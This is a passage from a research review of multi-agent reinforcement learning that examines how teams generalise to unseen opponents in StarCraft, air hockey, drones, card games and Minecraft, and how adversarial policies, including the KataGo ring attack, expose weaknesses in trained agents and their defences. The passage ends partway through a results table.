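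All these enemies come from one family of scripts in one simulator, so the test measures how well a team copes with new combinations of familiar settings. An enemy that retreats, sets an ambush or learns would be a bigger change and could widen the gap.

### Learned teams as opponents

In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) extended SMAC-HARD so that trained teams can play the enemy side. They trained and froze enemy teams using VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, another value-decomposition algorithm. On the maps 3m and 3s_vs_3z, the learners trained against five VDN and QMIX teams and then faced five QTRAN teams, so the held-out enemies came from a different algorithm rather than a different combination of settings.

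SLICR takes its goal from a formula in strategy logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "for every strategy of the enemy, our side has a strategy that wins". It turns the formula into a reward that measures how close the team is to satisfying it. A separate network condenses each agent's history into an embedding of 32 numbers meant to describe the current enemy. The network learns by reconstructing what the enemies see and do and predicting their next five actions.

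On 3s_vs_3z, SLICR won about 90% of its battles against the held-out teams, while LIAM, an earlier method that also infers what opponents are like, rarely won. Opponent inference can't explain the whole difference, because the two methods also trained with different rewards. LIAM used the game's usual reward, and replacing SLICR's reward formula with that one lowered its win rate against the held-out teams by up to 35 points.

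The strength of the enemy teams is also unknown. QTRAN may have produced weaker enemies than VDN and QMIX, which would make the held-out test easier. On the map 2s3z, three of the five enemies in each set were the game's built-in AI, at level 8 in the training set and level 10 in the held-out set. Michalski and colleagues found that the AI's level made no difference on three of SMAC's original maps. If that is also true here, most of the "unseen" enemies were familiar, and SLICR's identical win rates of 98% against both sets are unsurprising.

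Other researchers use SMAC-HARD mainly to make training harder. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) proposes an algorithm that keeps track of the second- and third-best joint actions in case one of them later becomes the best. The algorithm beat all its rivals on three maps with mixed scripts. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares its algorithm with MAPPO and others by plotting their win rates on SMAC-HARD during training. These scores measure how well a team copes with a mixture of scripts it has trained on, so a team could score well and still lose to a new script.

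### Was the new opponent stronger?

A team's win rate may drop against a new opponent because that opponent is stronger, because the team used to win by exploiting a quirk the new opponent doesn't have, or because the team knows how to beat both opponents but can't tell which one it is facing. All three explanations can be true at once, and the drop alone doesn't show which ones apply.

Researchers can test whether the new opponent is too strong to beat by training a fresh team against it, with the same algorithm and number of steps used for the old team. If the fresh team wins, the old team's losses must have a cause other than the opponent's strength. Deng and colleagues published enough results to make this comparison.

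| Map and algorithm | Trained and tested on the original enemy | Trained on the original enemy, tested on the mixture | Trained and tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM, QMIX | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| so_many_baneling, QMIX | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| 10m_vs_11m, QMIX | 95% | 0% | 68% |
| 2m_vs_1z, QMIX | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z, MAPPO | 97% | 54% | 94% |
| 3s_vs_5z, QMIX | 78% | 53% | 34% |

(The first column of results is from teams that trained for 2 million steps, and the other two are from teams that trained for 10 million.)

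On MMM, the new scripts are no harder for QMIX than the old one when it trains against them, so a stronger enemy can't explain why its win rate fell from 98% to 0%. On 2m_vs_1z, the five algorithms trained on the mixture won no battles, so the new enemy does seem harder there. 10m_vs_11m is somewhere in between.

In the last row, on 3s_vs_5z, QMIX teams that had never trained against the mixture did better against it than those that had. A fresh team's score depends on both the opponent's strength and how well the algorithm learns, so a low score on this check doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

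Researchers should also run the original scripted opponent in the new software. SMAC-HARD changes the maps to a two-player mode and sends both sides' orders through a new interface. A change of software can lower a team's score by itself, as it did when Michalski and colleagues moved teams from SMAClite to SMAC. Deng and colleagues don't report a test with the original script inside SMAC-HARD. That test matters more because of the exact zeros on 12 maps, since a small mismatch between the two versions could also make every team fail.

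Kim and colleagues could test whether the two sets of enemies differ in difficulty by swapping them, so that teams train on the held-out enemies and then face the seen ones. If the win rate drops in both directions, a difference in difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In another of their experiments, weakening both sets of enemies nearly closed the gap. When they replaced 40% of the enemy's actions on the medium set with random ones, MAPPO won 95.6% of its battles against seen configurations and 93.1% against held-out ones.

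### Did the team exploit a quirk?

The best way to test whether a team relies on an opponent's quirk is to remove the quirk and change nothing else. For the stuck zealots, a programmer could add one line to the original script that sends idle units to look for the team. If the win rate then collapsed, the team must have depended on the zealots getting stuck. SMAC-HARD replaces the whole script, which changes too many things at once to show this.

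Replays can help researchers decide which quirk to look for. On 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight one zealot. The original zealot turns towards whichever marine is attacking, so the marines can take turns attacking and keep it running back and forth. Deng and colleagues' new zealot keeps chasing one marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots. The old tactic no longer works and the new one is harder to learn, so the quirk and the enemy's strength both contribute to the drop.

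When a team loses to a weaker version of the opponent it trained against, that is a particularly clear sign that it depends on a quirk of the original. Kim and colleagues' results may hint at this. MAPPO won 53.7% of its battles against the medium set's seen enemies, but only 27.8% when 10% of those enemies' actions were random. Random mistakes should make an enemy easier to beat, unless the team relies on the enemy's exact reactions. But Kim and colleagues don't specify whether the teams also trained with the noise. If the teams did, the low score could come from poor training instead.

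### Could the team tell which opponent it faced?

Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on 10m_vs_11m against an enemy that always shoots the nearest unit, an enemy that always shoots the weakest, and a random choice between the two. After 2 million steps, both algorithms had perfect or near-perfect win rates against either enemy alone. Against the mixture, QMIX won 36.88% of games and MAPPO won 39.38%.

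The same algorithms beat each enemy separately, so neither is too strong, but the two require opposite responses. If the enemy shoots the nearest unit, a wounded marine should step back. If it shoots the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward and draw fire while the others attack. A team that doesn't know which enemy it faces will often respond wrongly and may lose several marines before it finds out.

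This may not be the whole explanation, because a team that trains on the mixture gets only about half as much practice against each enemy. On SMAC-HARD's own mixture for the same map, QMIX improved from 36% after 2 million steps to 68% after 10 million, so more training removed some of the difficulty.

Telling the team which enemy it is facing would show whether it struggles to recognise the enemy or to learn two different responses with one policy. The problem would be recognition if the informed team won nearly all its battles, and learning both responses if it still lost. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, researchers could give the team the enemy's five settings and starting distance, which would also work for held-out combinations.

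Kim and colleagues instead had MAPPO infer the enemy from its history, which raised the held-out win rate from 34.5% to 40.1%. They conclude that recognising the enemy isn't enough. That is plausible, but they don't report how accurately the network recognised the enemies. The win rate would be similar whether the network guessed poorly or recognised the enemy correctly but the team couldn't use that information.

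Rafieioskouei and colleagues compared SLICR with a version without an opponent embedding. The figures are medians over ten runs, first against seen opponents and then against held-out ones. In the two football tasks, one attacker tries to score against a goalkeeper and five defenders.

| Task | With the embedding | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m (win rate) | 99% / 89% | 96% / 87% |
| StarCraft, 2s3z (win rate) | 98% / 98% | 98% / 92% |
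| StarCraft, 3s_vs_3z (win rate) | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% |
| Football, all defenders behind the attacker (goals) | 47 / 37 | 12 / 14 |
| Football, two defenders in front (goals) | 40 / 44 | 24 / 12 |

On the StarCraft maps the embedding makes little difference, so one way of playing seems to work against nearly all these enemies. In football it makes a large difference, perhaps because some defending teams press the attacker and others wait near the goal. With two defenders in front, SLICR scored slightly more against held-out teams than against teams seen in training, which suggests the held-out teams were no harder to beat.

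The football results don't prove that recognising the opponent caused the improvement. The version with the embedding has almost twice as many parameters, and it also learns from predicting the defenders' actions. Researchers could test this by giving the trained attacker the embedding from a game against a different team. If it kept scoring as often, it wasn't using the embedding to identify its opponents.

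## Experiments that compare ways of choosing training opponents

To test whether different training opponents would prepare a team better for a new opponent, researchers can train the same learner several times, changing only the opponents it practises against, and compare the results. They can't determine this from a drop in win rate against the new opponent alone.

### One opponent or a pool

The clearest contrast comes from the simulated Robot Air Hockey Challenge, in which two robot arms with mallets play 15-minute matches. A robot gets a fault if the puck stays on its side for more than 15 seconds, and it loses a point for every three faults. The organisers, Liu, Günster and colleagues, supplied a frozen but reactive baseline player built on conventional planning and optimisation (*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, 2024).

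Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent only against this baseline and another against a pool of frozen opponents. The pool worked as follows:

1. Before training, Orsula filled the pool with the baseline and eight saved versions of each of three earlier agents (one balanced, one aggressive and one defensive), which makes 25 opponents.
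2. At the start of each episode, the program drew one opponent, with equal chances for all, and kept it until the episode ended, usually with a goal or a fault.
3. The learner updated its policy from these games, while the opponents stayed as they were.
4. After every 1,000 episodes, a frozen copy of the learner replaced a random member of the pool.

| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5 : 0.1 |
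| Pool-trained agent against the baseline | 6.1 : 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the pool-trained agent | 0.7 : 14.3 |

The baseline-trained agent scores more than twice as many goals against the baseline as the pool-trained agent does, but loses heavily to the pool-trained agent. Testing both agents only against the baseline would have predicted the wrong winner of that match. The pool-trained agent probably didn't play the baseline much, since the baseline was one of 25 opponents at first and could be removed whenever an opponent in the pool was replaced.

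The learning algorithm, DreamerV3, didn't prevent this overfitting, although Orsula had hoped it would. DreamerV3 builds a model of the game and practises on sequences that it generates with the model. Randomness in these sequences might have prepared the agent for new styles of play, but the opponent in them presumably behaves like the one in the recorded games.

The scores are too lopsided to be explained by luck in the matches, but there was only one agent of each kind, so luck in training could still have affected them. The pool-trained agent also benefited from the training of the three earlier agents, so variety may not explain all of its advantage. Orsula's tournament entry, which switched between the three styles depending on the score, came second of seven teams. The baseline-trained agent didn't take part, so the tournament doesn't show which kind of training works better against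 other teams' robots.

### Drawing the hard opponents more often

With equal chances for all opponents, a learner spends many games on opponents it already beats easily. Prioritised fictitious self-play changes the odds. Gavin and Bronz use it for their net-carrying drones, with three pursuers, one evader and a separate pool for each side. For the pursuers, the loop is:

1. In half of the episodes, the opponent is the latest frozen evader. In the other half, the program draws an evader from the pool and favours those that the pursuers do badly against.
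2. The evader's policy stays fixed throughout the episode, so the pursuers face a cooperative task and can learn with MAPPO.
3. Once the pursuers score well enough against the whole pool, a frozen copy of their policy joins their own pool.
4. The evader then trains in the same way against frozen pursuers.

The pursuers score 1 − t/τ if they catch the evader at step t of an episode of at most τ steps, 0 if a pursuer crashes or the evader survives, and 1 if the evader crashes. Each evader's chance of being drawn from the pool is proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the pursuers' average score against it. If the pursuers average 0.9, 0.5 and 0 against three evaders, the chances are about 1%, 20% and 79%.

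Gavin and Bronz compared these pursuers with two other groups. One trained only against a hand-written evader that flies away from its pursuers, and the other trained only against the latest version of a learning evader. The table shows how often each group caught each of four evaders in 10,000 episodes per pairing.

| Pursuers trained against | Hand-written evader | Evader trained on hand-written pursuers | Evader trained on the latest pursuers | Evader trained on a prioritised pool |
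|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-written evader | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| The latest evader | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| A prioritised pool | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers trained only against the hand-written evader almost never caught the evader from pool training. A pursuer crashed in 84.3% of those episodes, so the unfamiliar evader mostly won by causing crashes rather than by outlasting the pursuers.

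The pool-trained pursuers did well against all four evaders. They had trained alongside one of them, so their 88.4% against it is not a held-out result, but the other three were new to them.

The first column is more surprising. The pursuers in the top row trained on exactly this evader, yet both other groups caught it more often, so the top-row pursuers evidently fell short of a best response. In air hockey, by contrast, the specialist was the best player against its own opponent.

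### A population of learning teams

Leroy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with whole teams in a version of SMAC where both armies can learn. They used QMIX and two related algorithms, MAVEN and QVMix, on the maps 3m and 3s5z. Some teams trained against a scripted team that moves across the map and shoots the nearest enemy in range. Others trained against themselves, and a third group trained in populations of five learning teams, where each team played itself and the other four.

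After training, all the teams that used the same algorithm played each other for Elo ratings. Training in populations produced the best teams in five of the six combinations of map and algorithm. The exception was MAVEN on 3s5z, where the results of the three kinds of training differed less. Teams trained against the script did worst, and those trained by self-play came in between.

Two features of the test favour the populations. Each test group contained 50 teams from populations, ten from self-play and ten trained against the script, so most opponents came from populations too. The best of 50 teams is also likely to be better than the best of ten, even if the training methods are equally good. Leroy and colleagues found large differences between teams from the same population and concluded that anyone who trains this way has to pick the best team afterwards.

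They then added the script, which consists of two simple rules, to the test. On 3m, most of the trained teams rated higher than the script, but on 3s5z the script rated higher than every trained team, including those trained only against it. Populations produced the best of the trained teams on 3s5z.

### Two learning teams or nine frozen ones

The largest comparison is in *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the StarCraft II battle arena because SMAC teams always fight the same bot. It tests five algorithms that choose actions by their estimated returns (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN and IQL) and three that adjust policies directly (COMA, DOP and FOP).

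In the paired mode, two algorithms each control an army and both update their policies after their battles, so each team faces an opponent that is also learning. In the mixed mode, only one team learns. Its opponent in each battle is drawn at random from nine frozen players: one trained team from each of the eight algorithms, plus the built-in bot.

Win rates in the mixed mode mostly rose steadily, and DOP's average reached about 80%. In the paired mode they fluctuated, and some of the policy-based algorithms started well and then declined. Li and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the opponents' continual adaptation. On maps with equal armies, the average paired win rate over all eight algorithms can't rise much above 50%, however good the teams become, because one algorithm's win is another's loss.

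Li and colleagues also trained all eight algorithms against the built-in bot alone. Every team from the paired and mixed modes then fought every bot-trained team. Both groups won more often than the bot-trained teams, and the paired teams did slightly better than the mixed ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the paired teams' small lead to opponents that keep evolving. But they set the paired mode to 10 million training steps and recommended 2 million for the mixed mode, so the lead may come from more practice. The paired and mixed teams also didn't play each other in this test. Both groups outperformed the bot-trained teams, which is stronger evidence that variety among opponents helps, though the mixed teams may have had an unfair advantage. If the frozen teams in their pool had learned against the bot, as the arena's setup allows, the mixed teams had already practised against opponents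 like those in the test.

A second test used the bot as the opponent. On three of four maps, QMIX and DOP teams from the mixed mode learned to beat it faster than teams that had trained only against the bot, although they had faced it in only about one in nine training battles. On the 8m map, their final win rate was slightly below the 100% that the bot-trained teams reached. As with the drones, practice against other opponents seems to have helped teams beat the bot, at least early on.

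### A specialist that loses at its own speciality

With unlimited training, an agent should find a best response to its one frozen opponent. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested what happens with a small training budget of 320,000 games. Big 2 is a card game in which four players each try to get rid of their cards first.

Patwa compared three ways of choosing training opponents, using each with PPO and with Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final result of each possible move. Some agents played only against three copies of "Smart", a hand-written strategy that tries to keep useful combinations together. In current self-play, the latest policy controlled all four seats. In checkpoint self-play, the other seats went to the current policy or to one of up to 20 saved earlier versions. The table shows win rates over 1,000 games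 against three copies of each test opponent. "Greedy" always plays its weakest legal cards, and an average player would win 25% of games.

| Algorithm | Training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current self-play | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoint self-play | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current self-play | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
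| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoint self-play | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Current self-play did best in every column, including the one for Smart. Patwa suggests that Smart keeps steering games into the same few kinds of position, so the agent learns little about the rest of the game. In current self-play, the opponents also start weak and get stronger as the agent improves.

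A simpler explanation for part of the result is that current self-play gave the agent roughly four times as much experience from the same number of games. In self-play the agent learns from the decisions at all four seats, but against Smart it learns from only one.

Checkpoint self-play is a somewhat fairer comparison, because the seats played by older versions add nothing to the training data. It still beat Smart-only training with PPO, but did slightly worse with Monte Carlo Q. Each result comes from one training run, and a win rate near 40% over 1,000 games has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an agent trained against only one opponent always does best against that opponent, but only weak evidence about which opponents are best to train against.

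### Keeping outsiders in the pool

When a pool of opponents grows by adding copies of the learner, the copies soon outnumber the other opponents. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) studied training that keeps more room for those other opponents. The agents play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands in which a player who draws the exploding card without a "Defuse" card loses.

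Most agents first learned to imitate a set of teachers, then played 1.25 million games against a pool. The pool started with fixed opponents, mostly the teachers and earlier versions of them, and gained a copy of the learner every 10,000 games. A pool that started with 30 fixed opponents was about 80% copies by the end.

The draw favoured opponents that the learner beat about half the time. Each opponent's weight was x(1 − x), with a minimum of 0.01, where x is the learner's recent average score against that opponent. A weighted draw among three opponents against which the learner scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0 would pick them about 26%, 71% and 3% of the time. Gavin and Bronz's rule would have given most games to the third. To keep some variety, 30% of Ananda Kumar's draws ignored the weights.

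One recipe added a single rule that, with probability 0.4, the program chose only from the fixed opponents. Ananda Kumar compared it with four other recipes in a playoff among the 20 strongest agents. These agents also played against a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as text. GRPO, in the table, is a relative of PPO that compares each game's result with the average of a group of games.

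| Recipe (agents in the playoff) | Games against fixed opponents, late in training | Against language models | Against random player | Against rule-based bot | Average place in playoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied teachers, 40% rule (3) | 58% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| GRPO teachers (9) | 31% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| No teachers (2) | 3% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| PPO teachers (1) | 28% | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
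| Varied teachers, no 40% rule (5) | not recorded | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

The agents that trained against the most fixed opponents came first against every outsider but near the bottom against other trained agents. The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison because their training recipes differ only in the 40% rule. Agents trained with the rule scored 7.5 points higher against the language models but finished almost four places lower in the playoffs on average.

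Ananda Kumar suggests, but did not test, that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat strong players with similar strategies, while agents that keep meeting different opponents learn to handle unfamiliar play. But both training methods that used varied opponents included the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were unfamiliar to those agents. The language models were also weak, and Qwen3-30B won only half its games against the random player. The 40% rule may therefore have taught agents to beat weak players more reliably, whether or not they were familiar. It would have been better to test the agents against a strong opponent they had not met in training.

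The playoff was also biased, because nine of its 20 agents were checkpoints of one learner from the run with GRPO teachers. The three agents with the 40% rule all came from one run too, so the table compares five training runs rather than 20 independent agents.

An agent can do well in both tests. The playoff champion, which came from the run with GRPO teachers and without the 40% rule, won all 19 of its matches. It also scored 92.2% against the language models, too close to the leaders' 92.8% to tell them apart.

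### Agents that learn by taking notes

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that self-play can overfit as well, using teams of two language-model agents in Minecraft. Its system, TactiCrafter, ran mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After each two-minute game, TactiCrafter revises written notes about its tactics, how the game works and the other team's habits, without changing the model's parameters.

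In Mushroom War, teams harvest mushrooms and can sabotage each other's patches. In Dash & Dine, teams grow and cook food, and each can score with only three types of dish. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted team, then a sixth against either the same team or a different one.

| Game | Sixth opponent | Average points difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | Same | 0.33 | 33% |
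| Mushroom War | Different | −3.65 | 33% |
| Dash & Dine | Same | 2.73 | 60% |
| Dash & Dine | Different | −2.04 | 44% |

After only five games, TactiCrafter's notes were fitted to one opponent. Its points difference against a different team was still better than in a first game without notes, so some of what it had learned carried over.

Schipper and colleagues then had two copies of TactiCrafter play each other for 20 games, testing one copy against all the scripted teams every five games. The tested copy's average point difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 games of self-play in Mushroom War, but fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 games in Dash & Dine.

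They think this is because the opponent's plan matters more in Dash & Dine. There, a team benefits from knowing which crops the other team needs and destroying them, but this sabotage doesn't help against a team that cooks something else. In Mushroom War, most of the gain comes from harvesting faster, which helps against any opponent. The samples are small, with one game per scripted team in each test and three repetitions of the whole experiment.

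Schipper and colleagues suggest erasing the notes about the opponent before a new match and keeping the notes about the game, which is possible because the two are separate. They didn't test this. It would be hard to do with an ordinary neural network, where both kinds of knowledge are mixed in the parameters.

*SPIRAL* (2025) compares fixed opponents with self-play in a language model whose parameters do change. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on it, describes the loop:

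1. The program picks a two-player zero-sum game.
2. Two copies of the current model play it against each other.
3. The game's rules decide the winner, and each side gets +1, 0 or −1.
4. The program updates the model, taking into account which role each copy played.

*SPIRAL* also trained models against two fixed opponents, Mistral and Gemini. Training against either one failed, while the self-play model kept improving. The games were practice meant to improve the model's general reasoning, so this result is more about whether the training signal stays useful than about robustness to new opponents.

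### When freezing helps

A frozen opponent is most useful at the beginning of training. Leroy and colleagues' scripted opponent marches towards the learning team, so even an unskilled team gets into a fight and earns some reward. In self-play, two untrained teams first have to find each other. Frozen opponents also make progress visible in the reward, whereas Orsula's agent, which trained against a pool of opponents, earned about the same reward for most of its training even though its play kept improving.

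Later in training, a single frozen opponent holds the learner back if the learner can already beat it or has no realistic chance against it. A learner that never wins gets little information about how to win, and a small difference in strength can be enough to make it lose nearly every game. In Li and colleagues' arena, DOP was the best algorithm and COMA the weakest, but DOP almost always lost when COMA had six marines to its five.

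A weighted pool can adjust the difficulty only if it contains suitable opponents. Ananda Kumar's weights favoured even matches, but the agents trained with GRPO still won between 66% and 82% of their games late in training. They had the advantage of moving first in every training game, and many of their opponents were too weak. Self-play against the latest copy always provides an equally strong opponent, but it may provide only one style of play. A pool that mixes the latest copy with older copies and outsiders seems safest when future opponents are unknown.

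The size of the benefit remains uncertain, partly because "the same amount of training" can mean several things. Leroy and colleagues gave every team 10 million samples to learn from. By their count, that took 10 million steps of play against the script, 5 million in self-play (where both sides supply data), and at least 50 million for the populations. If simulation time is the limit, self-play is the most efficient method and the population looks much less attractive.

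The result can also depend on the choice of test opponents, as the two halves of Ananda Kumar's table show. A fairer test would use opponents that none of the compared training methods had produced, including some strong enough to beat all the learners. It would also repeat the fixed-opponent training with several opponents. Apart from *SPIRAL* and PillagerBench, the experiments that trained learners against a single frozen opponent each tried only one such opponent, so their poor results may partly reflect that particular script or bot.

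## Searches for the opponent that does most damage

A set of test opponents contains only players that someone thought to include. Researchers can find others by freezing the trained agent and training an opponent against it. In simple tag, they freeze the predators and train a prey to escape them. The predators' policies become part of the prey's transition rule, just as the frozen prey's policy became part of the predators' transition rule, so the prey has an ordinary single-agent problem. Researchers call the frozen agent the victim and the policy that learns to beat it an adversarial policy.

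### A lower bound on exploitability

A search may not find the worst opponent, but the victim's score against whatever opponent it does find can't be lower than its worst case. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, the gap between the best score any policy can guarantee and the victim's worst case:

exploitability ≥ best guaranteed score − victim's score against the opponent found

For the two guards who always go left, the best guarantee with a shared coin is 0.5, and their exploitability is also 0.5. If a search finds a prey that goes right 80% of the time, the guards score 0.2 against it, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.3. If the search gets stuck on a prey that goes right only 40% of the time, they score 0.6 and the bound is useless, although their exploitability is still 0.5.

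A successful search proves that the victim has a weakness. If the search fails, the victim may still have one, because the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place.

### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play against old versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that. They could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters, and could influence it only by moving their own bodies.

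The normal blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78%. The adversary had evidently been winning through its effect on what the runner observed.

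The runner could cope with most strange behaviour. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so testing against both would not have revealed the weakness. In a penalty shootout, however, the same two kinds of opponent won 30% to 50% of the time, which would have been enough to warn testers of a problem.

The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses. Against two of the three humanoid victims, the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did. These victims may be harder to exploit, or the search may have been too weak.

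Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the search against the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. A follow-up, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), reports that retraining made victims substantially more resilient to adversaries from several algorithms. The runner results suggest a harder test, which is to train new adversaries against the retrained victims.

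### KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might simply have reflected poor play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo. This free Go program combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search per move is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

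The adversary trained in games against frozen versions of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position, which helped it predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against the full program, so training started with early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a rule to KataGo to prevent the trick. They repeated the search against the patched program and found a deeper flaw: KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which would take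 over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

If both players take each colour equally often, a perfect player can guarantee an average score of at least 50%. KataGo scored 2.7% at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability would be at least 47 percentage points, close to the maximum.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. The results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, since KataGo beats strong humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

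### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

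Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* New adversaries beat all three. The first defence was KataGo's own, which by then included more positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was responsible for the flaw.

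| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, network from December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, network from December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, network from May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
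| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained version of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

A failed search for a strong adversary can make a network look more robust than it is, as the results for the nine-round defence show. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games against the defended network at 4,096 visits, and more training had stopped helping. Yet the last adversary in the series won 42% against the same network when it was given 16 times as much search.

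Similarly, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them during the nine rounds, but the last adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier searches had got stuck.

The defences did make attacks harder to find, and KataGo learned to beat any known adversary with fairly little computing. But this protection didn't extend to new variants of an attack, even ones that look much the same to humans. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, which limited how many attacks the defender could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play partly causes the flaw, because an agent that plays only an identical opponent may never explore some kinds of position.

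The May 2024 network is the newest these searches attacked. KataGo's training project was still active in 2025, so these results don't show how well its later networks would resist such attacks.

### Neutral units in StarCraft

Researchers have also attacked cooperative teams, but some of their adversaries have powers no ordinary opponent would. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stayed fairly close to the game's rules in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They froze trained StarCraft teams and let the adversary control only added units that belonged to neither army and took no direct part in the task. The adversary could not directly change what the victims observed or did, but its units could affect them through the shared environment.

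The adversary had no access to the victims' rewards or the full state of the battle. Its reward was based on signs of failure, such as damage to the victims and delay. A network with memory estimated how much each step had contributed, and was trained so that its estimates added up to a total calculated from the final result.

The neutral units cut the team's win rate from 95% to 8% on 8m, where eight marines fight eight others, and from 96% to 0% on MMM. In a driving simulator, the success rate of three cars on a highway fell from 100% to 12%.

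Some of the damage might come from the mere presence of unfamiliar units. What the units learned also mattered on 8m and MMM, where neutral units trained with the new method cut win rates by about 80 points, while those trained with an older type of reward cut them by about 20 and 15 points respectively. On 6h_vs_8z, both methods cut the win rate by about 90 points, so presence alone could explain more of the effect. A test with idle neutral units, like Gleave and colleagues' motionless blocker, would help separate the effect of presence from that of learned behavior.

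Retraining the victims against three fixed neutral adversaries raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate in normal play from 95% to 35%. (The map was MMM according to the text, but 6h_vs_8z according to the table's caption.) Peng, Zheng and colleagues also tried PATROL, an existing defence for two-player games, in a duel between two marines. The defended marine won 82% of its games under attack, but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them.

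### Breaking up the team

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) add no players in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary interferes with the team's own observations and actions, while the enemy army keeps its usual script. The attack has three steps:

1. It randomly divides the team into two groups, with the first no larger than the second.
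2. It blanks the parts of each agent's observations that reveal most about the other group's actions.
3. At some steps, it replaces the first group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the second group is doing.

The adversary measures these connections by mutual information, which Kim and colleagues use to divide the state. In the 8m scenario, the adversary often makes marines retreat when they should advance with the others.

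Lee, Kang and colleagues defend against the attack by training QMIX teams under it. A fixed attack of this kind changes the observations and the transition rule, but the result is still a Dec-POMDP, so ordinary algorithms can train on it. The table shows average win rates over five runs on 8m. The Wolfpack attack changes one agent's actions and then those of the teammates who respond, and the gradient attack makes small changes to observations.

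| Training | No attack | Gradient attack | Wolfpack attack | Coordination attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
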